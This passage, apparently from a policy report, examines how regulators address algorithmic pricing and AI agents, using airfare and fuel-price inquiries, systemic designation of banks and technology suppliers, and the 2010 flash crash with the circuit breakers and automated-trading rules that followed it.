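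The AGCM found no sign of collusion in the algorithms or in the fares. The airlines' systems differed considerably, and on the same route the highest average fare could be 80% above the lowest. The average one-way ticket cost about €70 in 2023, but fares jumped at busy times. Just before Christmas, more than half of the passengers flying to Sicily paid over €150. Comparable routes showed similar patterns, so an unusual algorithm on the island routes is unlikely to explain the jumps.

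The AGCM found a problem with how airlines display their prices. Customers see the basic fare first and the cost of bags and seats only later, which makes it harder to compare airlines. The AGCM suggested showing the main extras on the first page of search results. It did not order the airlines to do so, because the same websites sell flights across Europe and the Commission was already revising the EU rules on displaying fares. In *Sky-high airfares demand greater transparency*, the AGCM announced talks with the Commission instead. Italy's first inquiry under its no-fault power therefore ended with a report and a recommendation, as an ordinary inquiry would.

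### Petrol prices on a public feed

Governments have intervened more directly in petrol retailing. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a transparency unit within the Bundeskartellamt. Drivers can see these prices in apps and look for the cheapest station nearby.

Researchers disagree about the scheme's effect on prices. *Price Transparency Against Market Power*, by Felix Montag and Christoph Winter, compared German stations with French ones and found that margins fell after the scheme began. *The Impact of the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels on Gasoline Prices in Germany*, by Ralf Dewenter, Ulrich Heimeshoff and Hendrik Lüth (2017), found that prices rose. Both results depend on how well foreign prices indicate what would have happened in Germany without the scheme.

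Chile offers a cleaner test, because its government introduced online price disclosure in different regions at different times. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) found that margins rose by roughly a tenth on average. The increase was smaller where more drivers used the website to search for prices.

The UK adopted a public feed of fuel prices after the CMA's 2023 study of road fuel. Between 2019 and 2022, supermarkets had increased their fuel margins by about 6 pence a litre, which cost their customers around £900 million in 2022 alone. The CMA didn't accuse the supermarkets of a cartel. It cannot issue an order at the end of a market study, so it recommended compulsory publication of live prices. Some large retailers began publishing theirs voluntarily that year. The compulsory scheme, called Fuel Finder, started in February 2026 and requires stations to report a price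 change within 30 minutes. Its effect can't yet be estimated reliably because the scheme is new and began in a year of war and volatile oil prices.

### One price increase a day

Since 2011, Austria has allowed petrol stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time. Germany copied the rule in April 2026, with fines of up to €100,000. One aim was to help drivers who complained that the price had changed before they reached the station.

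The rule's effect on price levels is uncertain. A station that sets its price too low at noon cannot raise it until the next day, so it has a reason to start high and come down later. Rengier and Preetz describe the evidence from Austria as mixed. Maike Becker, Gregor Pfeifer and Karsten Schweikert (2021) found benefits for drivers, while Lea Bernhardt, Xenia Breiderhoff and Ralf Dewenter (2025) found no statistically significant effect on prices. Two other studies point to higher margins, but they are weaker evidence about Austria because one was a laboratory experiment and the other a theoretical model.

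The time of the daily increase may also matter. German drivers buy most fuel between 6 and 8 p.m., but prices under the new rule are likely to be lowest just before noon. An expert therefore told parliament that 8 p.m. would be a better time for the increase. The economy ministry must report on the rule after its first year.

A limit on price increases still lets stations enforce tacit coordination, because a station can punish a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, which remains legal at any time. The rule also gives all stations a common time to raise prices again.

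Something similar happened in Perth, Australia, where stations must announce the next day's price each afternoon and keep to it for 24 hours. *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, examines 15 years of prices there. Over about three years, the largest retailer raised prices on a particular day of the week to show its rivals when to follow. The big chains settled on Thursdays, and margins rose. Byrne and de Roos attribute this to leadership and experimentation by the firms. Publishing prices and limiting stations to one price change a day therefore did not prevent coordination, even without AI.

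### Faster rivals and better-informed drivers

A public price feed can discourage price cuts by helping rivals match them sooner. For example, two petrol stations on the same road might each earn 8 cents a litre on 500 litres an hour, or €40 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 800 litres an hour, it earns €48 an hour until the other matches the cut.

If the other station's manager notices the price cut after three hours, the first station has gained €24. If software reads the cut from a public feed within five minutes, the station gains only 67 cents, which is hardly worth the lower margin that follows.

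Drivers can read the same feed through apps. Suppose this attracts enough of them that the station sells 1,100 litres an hour after the cut. It now earns €66 an hour, but its extra profit in the five minutes before rivals respond is still only €2.17. Better-informed drivers therefore do little to encourage a temporary price cut when rivals respond almost at once. They matter more when one station has lower costs and can keep its price lower permanently.

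The best defence of publishing fuel prices is that stations could often already see their rivals' prices on the signs outside. A public feed therefore gives drivers more new information than it gives sellers, which would explain a fall in margins. This defence is weaker when sellers use software that tracks hundreds of stations at once.

German fuel prices had been public for more than three years before pricing software spread in 2017, so publication alone cannot explain the later rise in margins where competing stations adopted the software. But the software may have worked as well as it did because the data was available. The German study of pricing software could not test this because every German station reports to the same unit, which left the researchers with no comparable stations without a public price feed.

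Authorities can publish some price data and withhold the rest. Austria's official price comparison shows prices only for the cheapest stations in an area, which helps drivers and gives stations a reason to be among the cheapest. In November 2025, after the Bundeskartellamt raised concerns about bids to supply balancing power, Germany's electricity grid operators stopped publishing which grid area each bid came from. SZA explains that rivals could often use this information to identify the bidder. Withholding locations would not work for petrol, because drivers need to know where each price is available.

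### Inquiries into AI agents

A sector inquiry is well suited to finding out how firms use AI agents before there is a victim or a suspect. Clark and Ershov want a census of the software petrol stations use, and an authority could carry one out through a sector inquiry. It could ask each station which software it uses, who supplies it, what data the software receives and how often a person overrides it. The authority would also learn whether competing stations share a vendor.

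The airline inquiry is useful mainly as a baseline, because it gave the AGCM detailed records of fares from a time when AI had little influence on them. If fares later rise on routes where several airlines have moved to AI agents, the AGCM can compare them with the earlier figures. It could also repeat its tests with fictitious customers. Without such a baseline, an inquiry group investigating the ink market would have to reconstruct the old prices from whatever records the sellers had kept.

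The same example shows how quickly findings can go out of date. An airline can move from a trial of AI to full use in less than the 25 months the inquiry took, so a finding that firms barely use AI is no reason to leave the market alone for years. Repeating a short set of standard questions every six months would probably be more useful than another long report.

An inquiry also covers only the sector and the kind of problem that the law allows. A personal agent may book a clinic, a restaurant and a flight on the same afternoon, and its developer may sell to none of those industries. The Commission can study a practice across sectors, but it must tie its questions to restrictive agreements or abuse of dominance. Germany and Italy can order remedies only for harm to competition, which does not include wasted appointments. The no-fault power has not yet changed any firm's conduct in either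 country.

For continuous monitoring, Germany's transparency unit is a better model than an inquiry. An authority could require large marketplaces to automatically report price changes and which sellers use agents, just as German petrol stations report their prices. It should publish the data more slowly than the German unit does, since the agents could read it too.

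## Designating systemically important banks and technology suppliers

Designation is a formal decision that a firm is important enough to carry extra duties, whatever its conduct. It lets financial regulators begin with a single firm, whereas competition authorities usually begin with a market that works badly. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators built a worldwide system for designating banks, and since 2025 European and British authorities have applied the same idea to companies that supply banks with technology. Developers of AI models may be designated next, because one model can power the agents of many lenders and traders.

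### How regulators score the largest banks

In financial law, systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads until the financial system can no longer perform functions such as making payments and lending. Even a well-run bank can be a source of this risk if it is large and other firms depend on it. Size also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Investors who expect a government to rescue a bank will lend to it at low interest rates and with little scrutiny.

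The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, published measures against both problems in November 2011. The FSB also named the first group of global systemically important banks that month, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). It identifies these banks using a scoring method from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation. The method uses 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories.

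1. Size is the bank's total exposures, which are roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised.
2. Cross-border activity is what the bank owes and is owed abroad.
3. Interconnectedness is what it owes to other financial firms and they owe to it, plus the securities it has issued.
4. Substitutability covers services that other banks would struggle to take over, such as processing payments and holding securities for investors.
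5. Complexity covers privately traded derivatives, assets with no market price, and securities the bank holds to trade or sell.

For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks:

indicator score = (bank's amount / sample total) × 10,000

The result is in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so a bank with 3% of the sample's exposures scores 300 for size. The committee averages the indicators within each category, using fixed weights, and then averages the five categories. It caps substitutability at 500 because a few banks dominate payments and custody and would otherwise get very high scores for that alone. The following figures are for an imaginary bank.

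| Category | Share of sample total | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 3% | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | 4% | 400 |
| Interconnectedness | 2.5% | 250 |
| Substitutability | 6% | 500 (capped) |
| Complexity | 3.5% | 350 |
| Average | | 360 |

A score of 130 or more puts a bank on the list of global systemically important banks, and supervisors can add a bank with a lower score if they judge it important enough. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital. The 2026 list, which the Chinese news service 第一财经 described in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), has 29 banks.

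| Score | Bucket | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130–229 | 1 | 1% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 2 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 3 | 2% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 4 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 5 | 3.5% | none |

The percentages apply to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. If the imaginary bank has $1 trillion of them, it needs an extra $20 billion of shareholders' money to absorb losses. If it cut its share of the complexity indicators from 3.5% to 1.8%, its score would fall to 326 and the extra requirement to $15 billion. Regulators want banks to make such cuts, but some shrink only for the reporting date. Luis Garcia, Ulf Lewrick and Taja Sečnik found in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (2021) that banks in the EU did this at year-end, which lowered some banks' capital requirements.

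A bank's score does not depend on whether it has behaved well. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket in 2026 and Japan's MUFG moved down because their business had changed, chiefly in the complexity indicators. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals and each bank's figures, so a bank can check how its score was calculated.

The method measures each bank only against the others, so the scores don't reflect a rise in risk that all the banks share. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, no score would change, though the system as a whole would probably be more fragile.

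### Four American companies

The United States extended designation beyond banks because of AIG, an insurer that had sold guarantees on mortgage investments. In September 2008 AIG ran out of cash to honour the guarantees, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to keep the losses from spreading to the banks that had bought them.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators under the Treasury secretary. The council can put a non-bank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if US financial stability could be threatened by either the company's "material financial distress" or the nature, size, interconnectedness or mix of its activities. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary.

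The council has designated four companies in this way, and none of them is still under designation.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after large sales of assets |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

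GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, sold more than half its assets and relied less on short-term borrowing, and the council then removed its designation. Supporters of designation can fairly call that a success, though General Electric had other reasons to leave banking. MetLife, a life insurer, instead sued to overturn its designation.

Judge Rosemary Collyer set aside MetLife's designation for two main reasons. First, the council had departed from its own 2012 guidance without explanation. Under that guidance, the council was to assess both how vulnerable a company was to distress and how much damage its distress would do. With MetLife, the council assumed the distress and examined only the damage, without estimating the losses that other firms would suffer. Second, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, and the judge held that a regulator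 cannot weigh a rule's benefits while ignoring its costs. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018.

The MetLife ruling shows how hard it can be to regulate a firm for something that hasn't happened. MetLife was not in distress, so the Financial Stability Oversight Council had no failure to cite, and an estimate of losses from a hypothetical collapse depends heavily on assumptions about who would panic. A regulator would have the same difficulty with an AI developer whose model has never failed.

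The council could not designate a typical AI developer, because the Act covers only companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85% of their assets in them. A developer that also sells to hospitals and software firms falls far short of both thresholds. A separate 1962 law lets American bank regulators examine the services a supplier performs for banks, but it has no equivalent of systemic designation.

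### Regulating firms or regulating activities

The council has revised its guidance each time the White House has changed parties since 2019. That year it adopted an activities-based approach, which starts with a risky practice and asks existing regulators to address it wherever it occurs. It also promised to estimate how likely a company was to fail and to compare the costs and benefits of designation. In 2023 the council again gave designating firms the same priority as the activities-based approach and, as Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023) explains, dropped the cost-benefit test.

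American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the Treasury secretary in 2025 to repeal the 2023 guidance. On 25 March 2026, the council voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 approach. Under the proposal, it would designate a company only if a risk "cannot be, or is not, adequately addressed" through an activities-based approach (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Debevoise expects a longer and narrower path to designation (*Back to the Future*, 2026). The comment period closed on 14 May.

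The political dispute over designation reflects a disagreement about where systemic risk comes from. Supervising a few giants makes sense if they are the source, but if the risk comes from many firms doing the same thing, supervising one of them achieves little and gives its competitors an advantage. For example, 50 funds might each hold 1% of a bond market and promise to repay investors on the day they ask. If investors rush to withdraw, the funds will all sell at once. A rule on how quickly any fund may promise repayment would reduce that risk more than designating one of them.

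Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues described such firms in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009) as systemic "as part of a herd". Most of the AI agent failures in the earlier examples are herd problems. The 50 agents that each take two clinic appointments are individually trivial, as is a single petrol station with pricing software.

Defenders of designation reply that activities are hard to regulate. The council can only recommend activity rules to other regulators, who may refuse, and American insurance is regulated mostly by the 50 states. A list of activities can also miss the danger in a combination of them. AIG's guarantees were less visible because an otherwise ordinary insurer had sold them. The two approaches therefore work better together than as alternatives, and the fixed order required by the 2026 proposal mainly adds delay where the case for designating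 a firm is already clear.

### Critical suppliers in the UK

Banks increasingly depend on the same few technology companies. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms at once. Each bank can manage its own contract with a cloud provider, but it can't see how many other banks would fail at the same time.

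The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the UK Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure in its services, or a disruption to them, could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to financial firms' activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. It normally acts on a recommendation from the regulators, and HM Treasury (2024) expects to take about six months over each one.

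A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, including requirements to act with integrity and prudence and to be open with regulators. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares these rules to the high-level principles for financial firms. More detailed rules require the supplier to map the resources behind each critical service, test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents and plan for an orderly end to the service. The regulators can demand information, give directions and, as a last resort, restrict what the supplier sells to financial firms.

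The powers went unused for three years. In a January 2026 report, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and in April its chair complained of "apparent inertia", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

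None of the nine is primarily an AI developer, though Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their clouds. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* limits oversight to the systemic services a supplier provides to finance, so designating a company does not automatically cover its models. The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability confirms in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if the failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability.

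The list includes BlackRock, whose Aladdin platform many investment firms use to measure risk and manage portfolios. Suppose bond prices fall, Aladdin shows every user a higher risk, and they all sell bonds to reduce it, which pushes prices down further. The shared platform may have helped cause the crash without any failure or disruption, the events that justify designation. An AI model behind many trading agents could contribute to a crash in the same way.

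### The EU's list

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It covers providers of information and communication technology, a category wide enough to include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, designate critical providers under four criteria:

- the effect on financial services if the provider suffered a large-scale operational failure
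- the importance of the financial firms that rely on it
- how far those firms depend on it for critical functions
- how hard it would be to replace

The authorities get much of their evidence from the registers of technology contracts that every financial firm must keep. They published the first list of critical technology providers on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies, including the four large cloud providers, Bloomberg, IBM, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, but no specialist AI model developer. Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers* describes the companies' services as ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services.

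One of the three authorities becomes the provider's lead overseer. It can request documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider that refuses to supply information risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but the provider has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. If it ignores a serious risk, national regulators can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. A regulator would hesitate to do this when banks can't replace the supplier, so the UK's power to give directions to the supplier itself is more practical.

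The next failure could start at a company on neither list. The security firm CrowdStrike is not among the nine British designations or the EU's first 19, but a faulty update it released in July 2024 crashed computers around the world. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) puts the losses at about $5.4 billion.

### Scoring an AI model provider

UK financial firms already rely heavily on outside suppliers for AI. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2026 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms said matter most, up from 35% in 2024, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Three providers accounted for 44% of all the models that firms reported in the 2024 survey, according to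 Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). About 80% of firms in the 2026 survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Only about 100 firms completed all the questions in that survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

Suppose, however, that one developer's model supports 12% of British lending and trading by value. The developer would score almost nothing on the Basel Committee's indicators, because it has no derivatives, holds no securities for investors and owes banks little. The committee's categories are still a useful starting point if a regulator replaces the indicators.

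| Bank category | Possible indicator for a model provider | Imaginary result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Share of UK lending and trading that relies on the model | 12% |
| Cross-border activity | The same share in other large financial centres | 8% |
| Interconnectedness | Share of large financial firms that use the model, directly or through another supplier | 30% |
| Substitutability | Share of critical services that could not switch models within a day | 20% |
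| Complexity | Share of agents built on the model that act alike in a simulated shock | 60% |

Cross-border activity and substitutability transfer most easily. Substitutability should lose its cap, because the difficulty of switching is the main reason to worry about a shared supplier. Size has to measure reliance on the model instead of the developer's balance sheet, since a small company can supply a widely used model. To measure interconnectedness, a regulator would need to trace indirect use. A lender might buy fraud-detection software from one firm and a chatbot from another without knowing that both run on the same model. Contract registers like the EU's could reveal this if suppliers had to name the models their products run on.

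Complexity needs replacing altogether as a criterion for designating suppliers of shared models. Supervisors use it to judge how hard a bank would be to wind up, but for a shared model they need to know whether its users will all do the same thing. Breeden writes that the Bank of England is already working on simulations of when trading agents herd together.

The average of the five results is 26%, or 2,600 basis points, but it can't be meaningfully compared with the threshold of 130 basis points for banks. The bank scores divide a fixed total among about 75 banks, so the average score is about 133 and the threshold picks out roughly the banks above average. The shares in the imaginary example don't divide a fixed total, because a bank can use several models and most lending may use none. A regulator would have to choose a new threshold without any history of model failures to guide it.

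Averaging also gives misleading scores, because a new model with no customers would score 1,200 if its agents behaved alike in 60% of simulated cases. Similar behaviour is dangerous only when many firms use the model, so the regulator should multiply the two figures. If the model's 12% share also holds for trading alone, and 60% of the traders using it sell at once, traders who account for 7.2% of the market are selling together. If only 20% sell, the figure is 2.4%. Making the agents behave less alike can therefore reduce the risk as much as taking customers away from the developer.

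### Where designation fits failures among AI agents

Designation works best when one supplier is a shared point of failure. The trade body UK Finance lists a precautionary shutdown among the ways a common provider could disrupt several firms. If a developer withdrew its model after discovering a security flaw, for example, every bank whose agents use the model would lose those agents at the same time. The banks might then all switch to the second-largest provider at once and overload it, even though each was following a sensible backup plan. A regulator that oversees the suppliers can compare the banks' plans and check whether the second provider has enough capacity, which no bank can do alone.

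Some shared faults cause no outage. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record firms and academics discussing errors that spread slowly across companies and may become apparent only when someone compares the companies. Suppose, for example, that every lender wrongly refuses 10% of sound borrowers, and that each borrower tries three lenders. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, about one sound borrower in 1,000 is wrongly refused by all three. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the figure is one in ten.

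Each lender's own error rate is 10% in both cases, so an inspection of any one of them would find nothing new. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) shows a related effect, in which the overall quality of firms' decisions can fall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. A regulator with information from the developer and the lenders could detect the pattern. The present laws would let it ask for much of that information once it has designated the developer. But these laws focus on keeping services running, and a lending model that is wrong for 10% of borrowers might run without interruption for years.

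The duties would therefore have to change along with the list of firms. Extra capital suits a bank because it absorbs losses on loans, but it would not stop trading agents from selling together. It would be more useful to require a model provider to give banks long notice before retiring a model and to release updates in stages. If 40 lenders use the model and the provider gives each update to four of them first, a bad update can be caught before it reaches the other 36. The provider could also be required to test how agents from different customers behave together, which no customer can do because none has access to the others' agents.

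Like strategic market status, designation in finance does little to help when the agents have no common supplier. Even if one developer supplied most of the agents that book clinic appointments, financial law would not cover that developer. Parliament would need to create a similar power for health care or for consumer services generally.

### Whether to designate model providers now

The best reason to act early is that customers can't supervise their suppliers. In the 2026 survey, 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build, and 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor. A small insurer can't make a leading AI developer explain its model, but a regulator can. Firms' dependence on these suppliers is also likely to grow. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that recent incidents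 had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, and that common providers were connecting financial firms more closely. The UK took three years to get from the Act to its first designation, so waiting for a serious failure would leave a long gap in oversight.

However, most financial agents still have little autonomy, so a model failure today would often cause inconvenience rather than a crisis. A premature decision could repeat the MetLife problem, with a regulator asserting a danger that it cannot measure. Market shares also change quickly, so a developer with 12% of lending this year might have 3% by the time the Treasury has spent six months on the recommendation. The Treasury can remove a designation, but frequent changes would be costly for the firms.

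Moral hazard is a more serious objection. Banks on the global list must hold extra capital, partly to offset any impression that governments would rescue them. A designated AI developer would not have to hold this capital. Investors might assume that the state would rescue it, and banks might stop checking its models because a regulator seems to be doing so. British rules forbid suppliers from presenting designation as official approval, and banks remain responsible for their own suppliers. That responsibility will be hard to enforce when most firms already rely on vendors' own assurances.

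The danger of an expected rescue is easier to reduce. A failed bank's creditors need their money back, but a failed model developer's customers mainly need the model to keep running, and another company can run it if it has the files and enough computers. A regulator could require the developer to deposit the files with a trustee and pay for a rehearsal of the handover. The agents could then keep working even if the developer's shareholders lost everything.

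Critics also worry that designation will entrench the suppliers on the list. If banks treat the list as a mark of quality, they will choose those suppliers, and a challenger will find it harder to win its first large customer. Compliance costs work against this advantage, since designated firms bear them and smaller rivals don't. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight. In the United States, MetLife went to court to remove its designation, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that firms don't always see the label as an advantage. But MetLife faced the prospect of stricter capital rules. Suppliers face lighter duties and sell mainly to cautious banks, so for them the label may well be worth having.

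A sensible compromise would be for regulators to first require financial firms to report which models their important systems use, including models inside other suppliers' products. Regulators could then designate a developer only if the reports show that many critical services could not do without it. This would measure dependence directly, unlike the EU AI Act's threshold for computing power, which indicates how capable a model is. Regulators also have trading rules that apply to every participant, regardless of size or supplier, and can stop a wave of selling within seconds.

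## Trading halts and automated-trading rules after the 2010 flash crash

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows trading when prices move beyond a set limit. US exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988. Regulators rewrote them after 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5–6% in under five minutes and then recovered, although no news explained either movement. A halt doesn't require an inquiry or hearing, so it can take effect within a fraction of a second, whereas a market investigation takes years. After the crash, regulators in several countries also placed new duties on firms that trade by algorithm.

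### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint reconstruction of the crash almost five months later. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000. The times below are Eastern.

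| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | Fast traders that had bought some of these contracts begin to sell, and the price falls 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 | In 14 seconds, fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
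| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which cost about $40 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The fund company, Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect its shares against a fall in the market. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of this size, but this one took about 20 minutes.

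The rule went wrong because volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new investor has arrived. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to study the firms that normally buy and resell within the day. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The fastest of these firms reacted to prices as they had on the three previous days, so an inspector watching any one of them would have seen nothing unusual in how it traded.

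By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-mini contracts had shrunk to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number that morning. The price had just dropped 12.75 index points in half a second. CME Group's exchange had software that paused trading when a chain of automatic sales was about to move the price more than six points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could be filled. An auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

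CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery and urged regulators to require similar ones in every market. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that trade reports for a large share fund were increasingly delayed as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and prices began to recover almost immediately. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and the pause may have helped clear the backlog.

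The pause covered only the futures market. Shares traded on many competing venues with no common rule for halting trading, and some kept falling. When real offers to buy ran out, sell orders were filled at placeholder quotes of a cent, which dealers had posted without expecting anyone to use them. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. They chose the 60% threshold after the crash. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15.90 got it back, but one who had sold for $16.10 did not.

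### Whether Navinder Sarao caused the crash

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London. He had been spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. One of his programs typically placed five large sell orders at different prices, all slightly too high to attract a buyer. When the market moved, the program adjusted the prices within half a second to keep them too high.

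In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted turning this program on about 14 times on 6 May 2010. While it was running, its orders made up more than 20% of the sell side of the order book on average. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing and admitted gains of at least $12.9 million over about five years. CFTC (2016) announced a proposed settlement of its own case, with sanctions of more than $38 million. In the settlement, he admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail.

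According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CFTC's complaint alleged that Sarao's activity had "directly contributed" to the crash. He admitted the allegations when he settled, but his admission is weak evidence that his activity contributed to the crash, because he knew no better than anyone else why the market fell.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim using the full record of orders, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders piled up in the hour before the crash, consistent with the spoofing charge, but only at prices well above the market. On the days the researchers sampled, such distant orders had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that the fund's sale, in an already nervous market, was enough to explain the crash. They argue that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash, even if it would not have happened without him. They concede that some algorithms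 may have noticed his orders and withdrawn, which nobody can now rule out.

A wrongdoer was therefore active in the market that day, but probably no one was culpable for the crash itself. The fund company looks careless in hindsight for using a program that ignored price, but selling this way was legal. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit". Prosecuting Sarao removed a fraudster from the market, but it did nothing about large automated sales or how fast traders respond to them. The exchanges had begun to introduce new halts five years before his arrest.

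### Halts for the whole market and for single shares

The old market-wide circuit breaker could not have helped on 6 May. It halted trading after a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, but only if the fall came before 2:30 p.m. Under the rules in force since April 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

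For most large companies' shares, a price band keeps trades within 5% of the average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $40, the band runs from $38 to $42. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $38 for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes on every exchange. Bands are wider for smaller companies and near the end of the day. The band follows the average down, so a share can still lose half its value on bad news, but it can no longer fall from $40 to a cent in three minutes.

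The bands also reduce the need to cancel trades afterwards. This is fairer to traders, who know the limits in advance. Cancelling trades can harm people who acted sensibly. For example, a dealer who bought a share at $15 during the crash and resold it at $30 might have the first trade cancelled and still have to honour the second.

### Duties on firms that trade automatically

A halt acts on the whole market after prices have moved, while other rules are meant to prevent a single firm's software from causing the movement. The EU's revised Markets in Financial Instruments Directive has imposed such rules since January 2018, and the UK kept them when it left the EU. They cover any investment firm whose computers decide the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement, so they already apply to a firm that lets an AI agent trade.

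The firm must test an algorithm before using it and after any substantial change, and check each year that its systems can withstand stress. It must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and limit how many messages it sends. Staff must monitor trading as it happens. The firm must also have a kill function, which cancels all its outstanding orders at once. The exchange must also test its own systems and halt trading when prices move sharply.

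Two accidents show the value of these controls. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because its staff could not find the cause. A working kill function would have prevented most of the loss. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to an algorithm that sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Two years later, UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

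Both accidents began with a fault in one firm, but the fast traders of 2010 had no such fault and could have passed most of these tests. Firms must check that an algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading, but they don't have to test it against their competitors' real algorithms, which they have no right to see. An individual whose personal agent trades through a broker's app isn't an investment firm, so any duty to control those orders would fall on the broker.

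### August 2015 and March 2020

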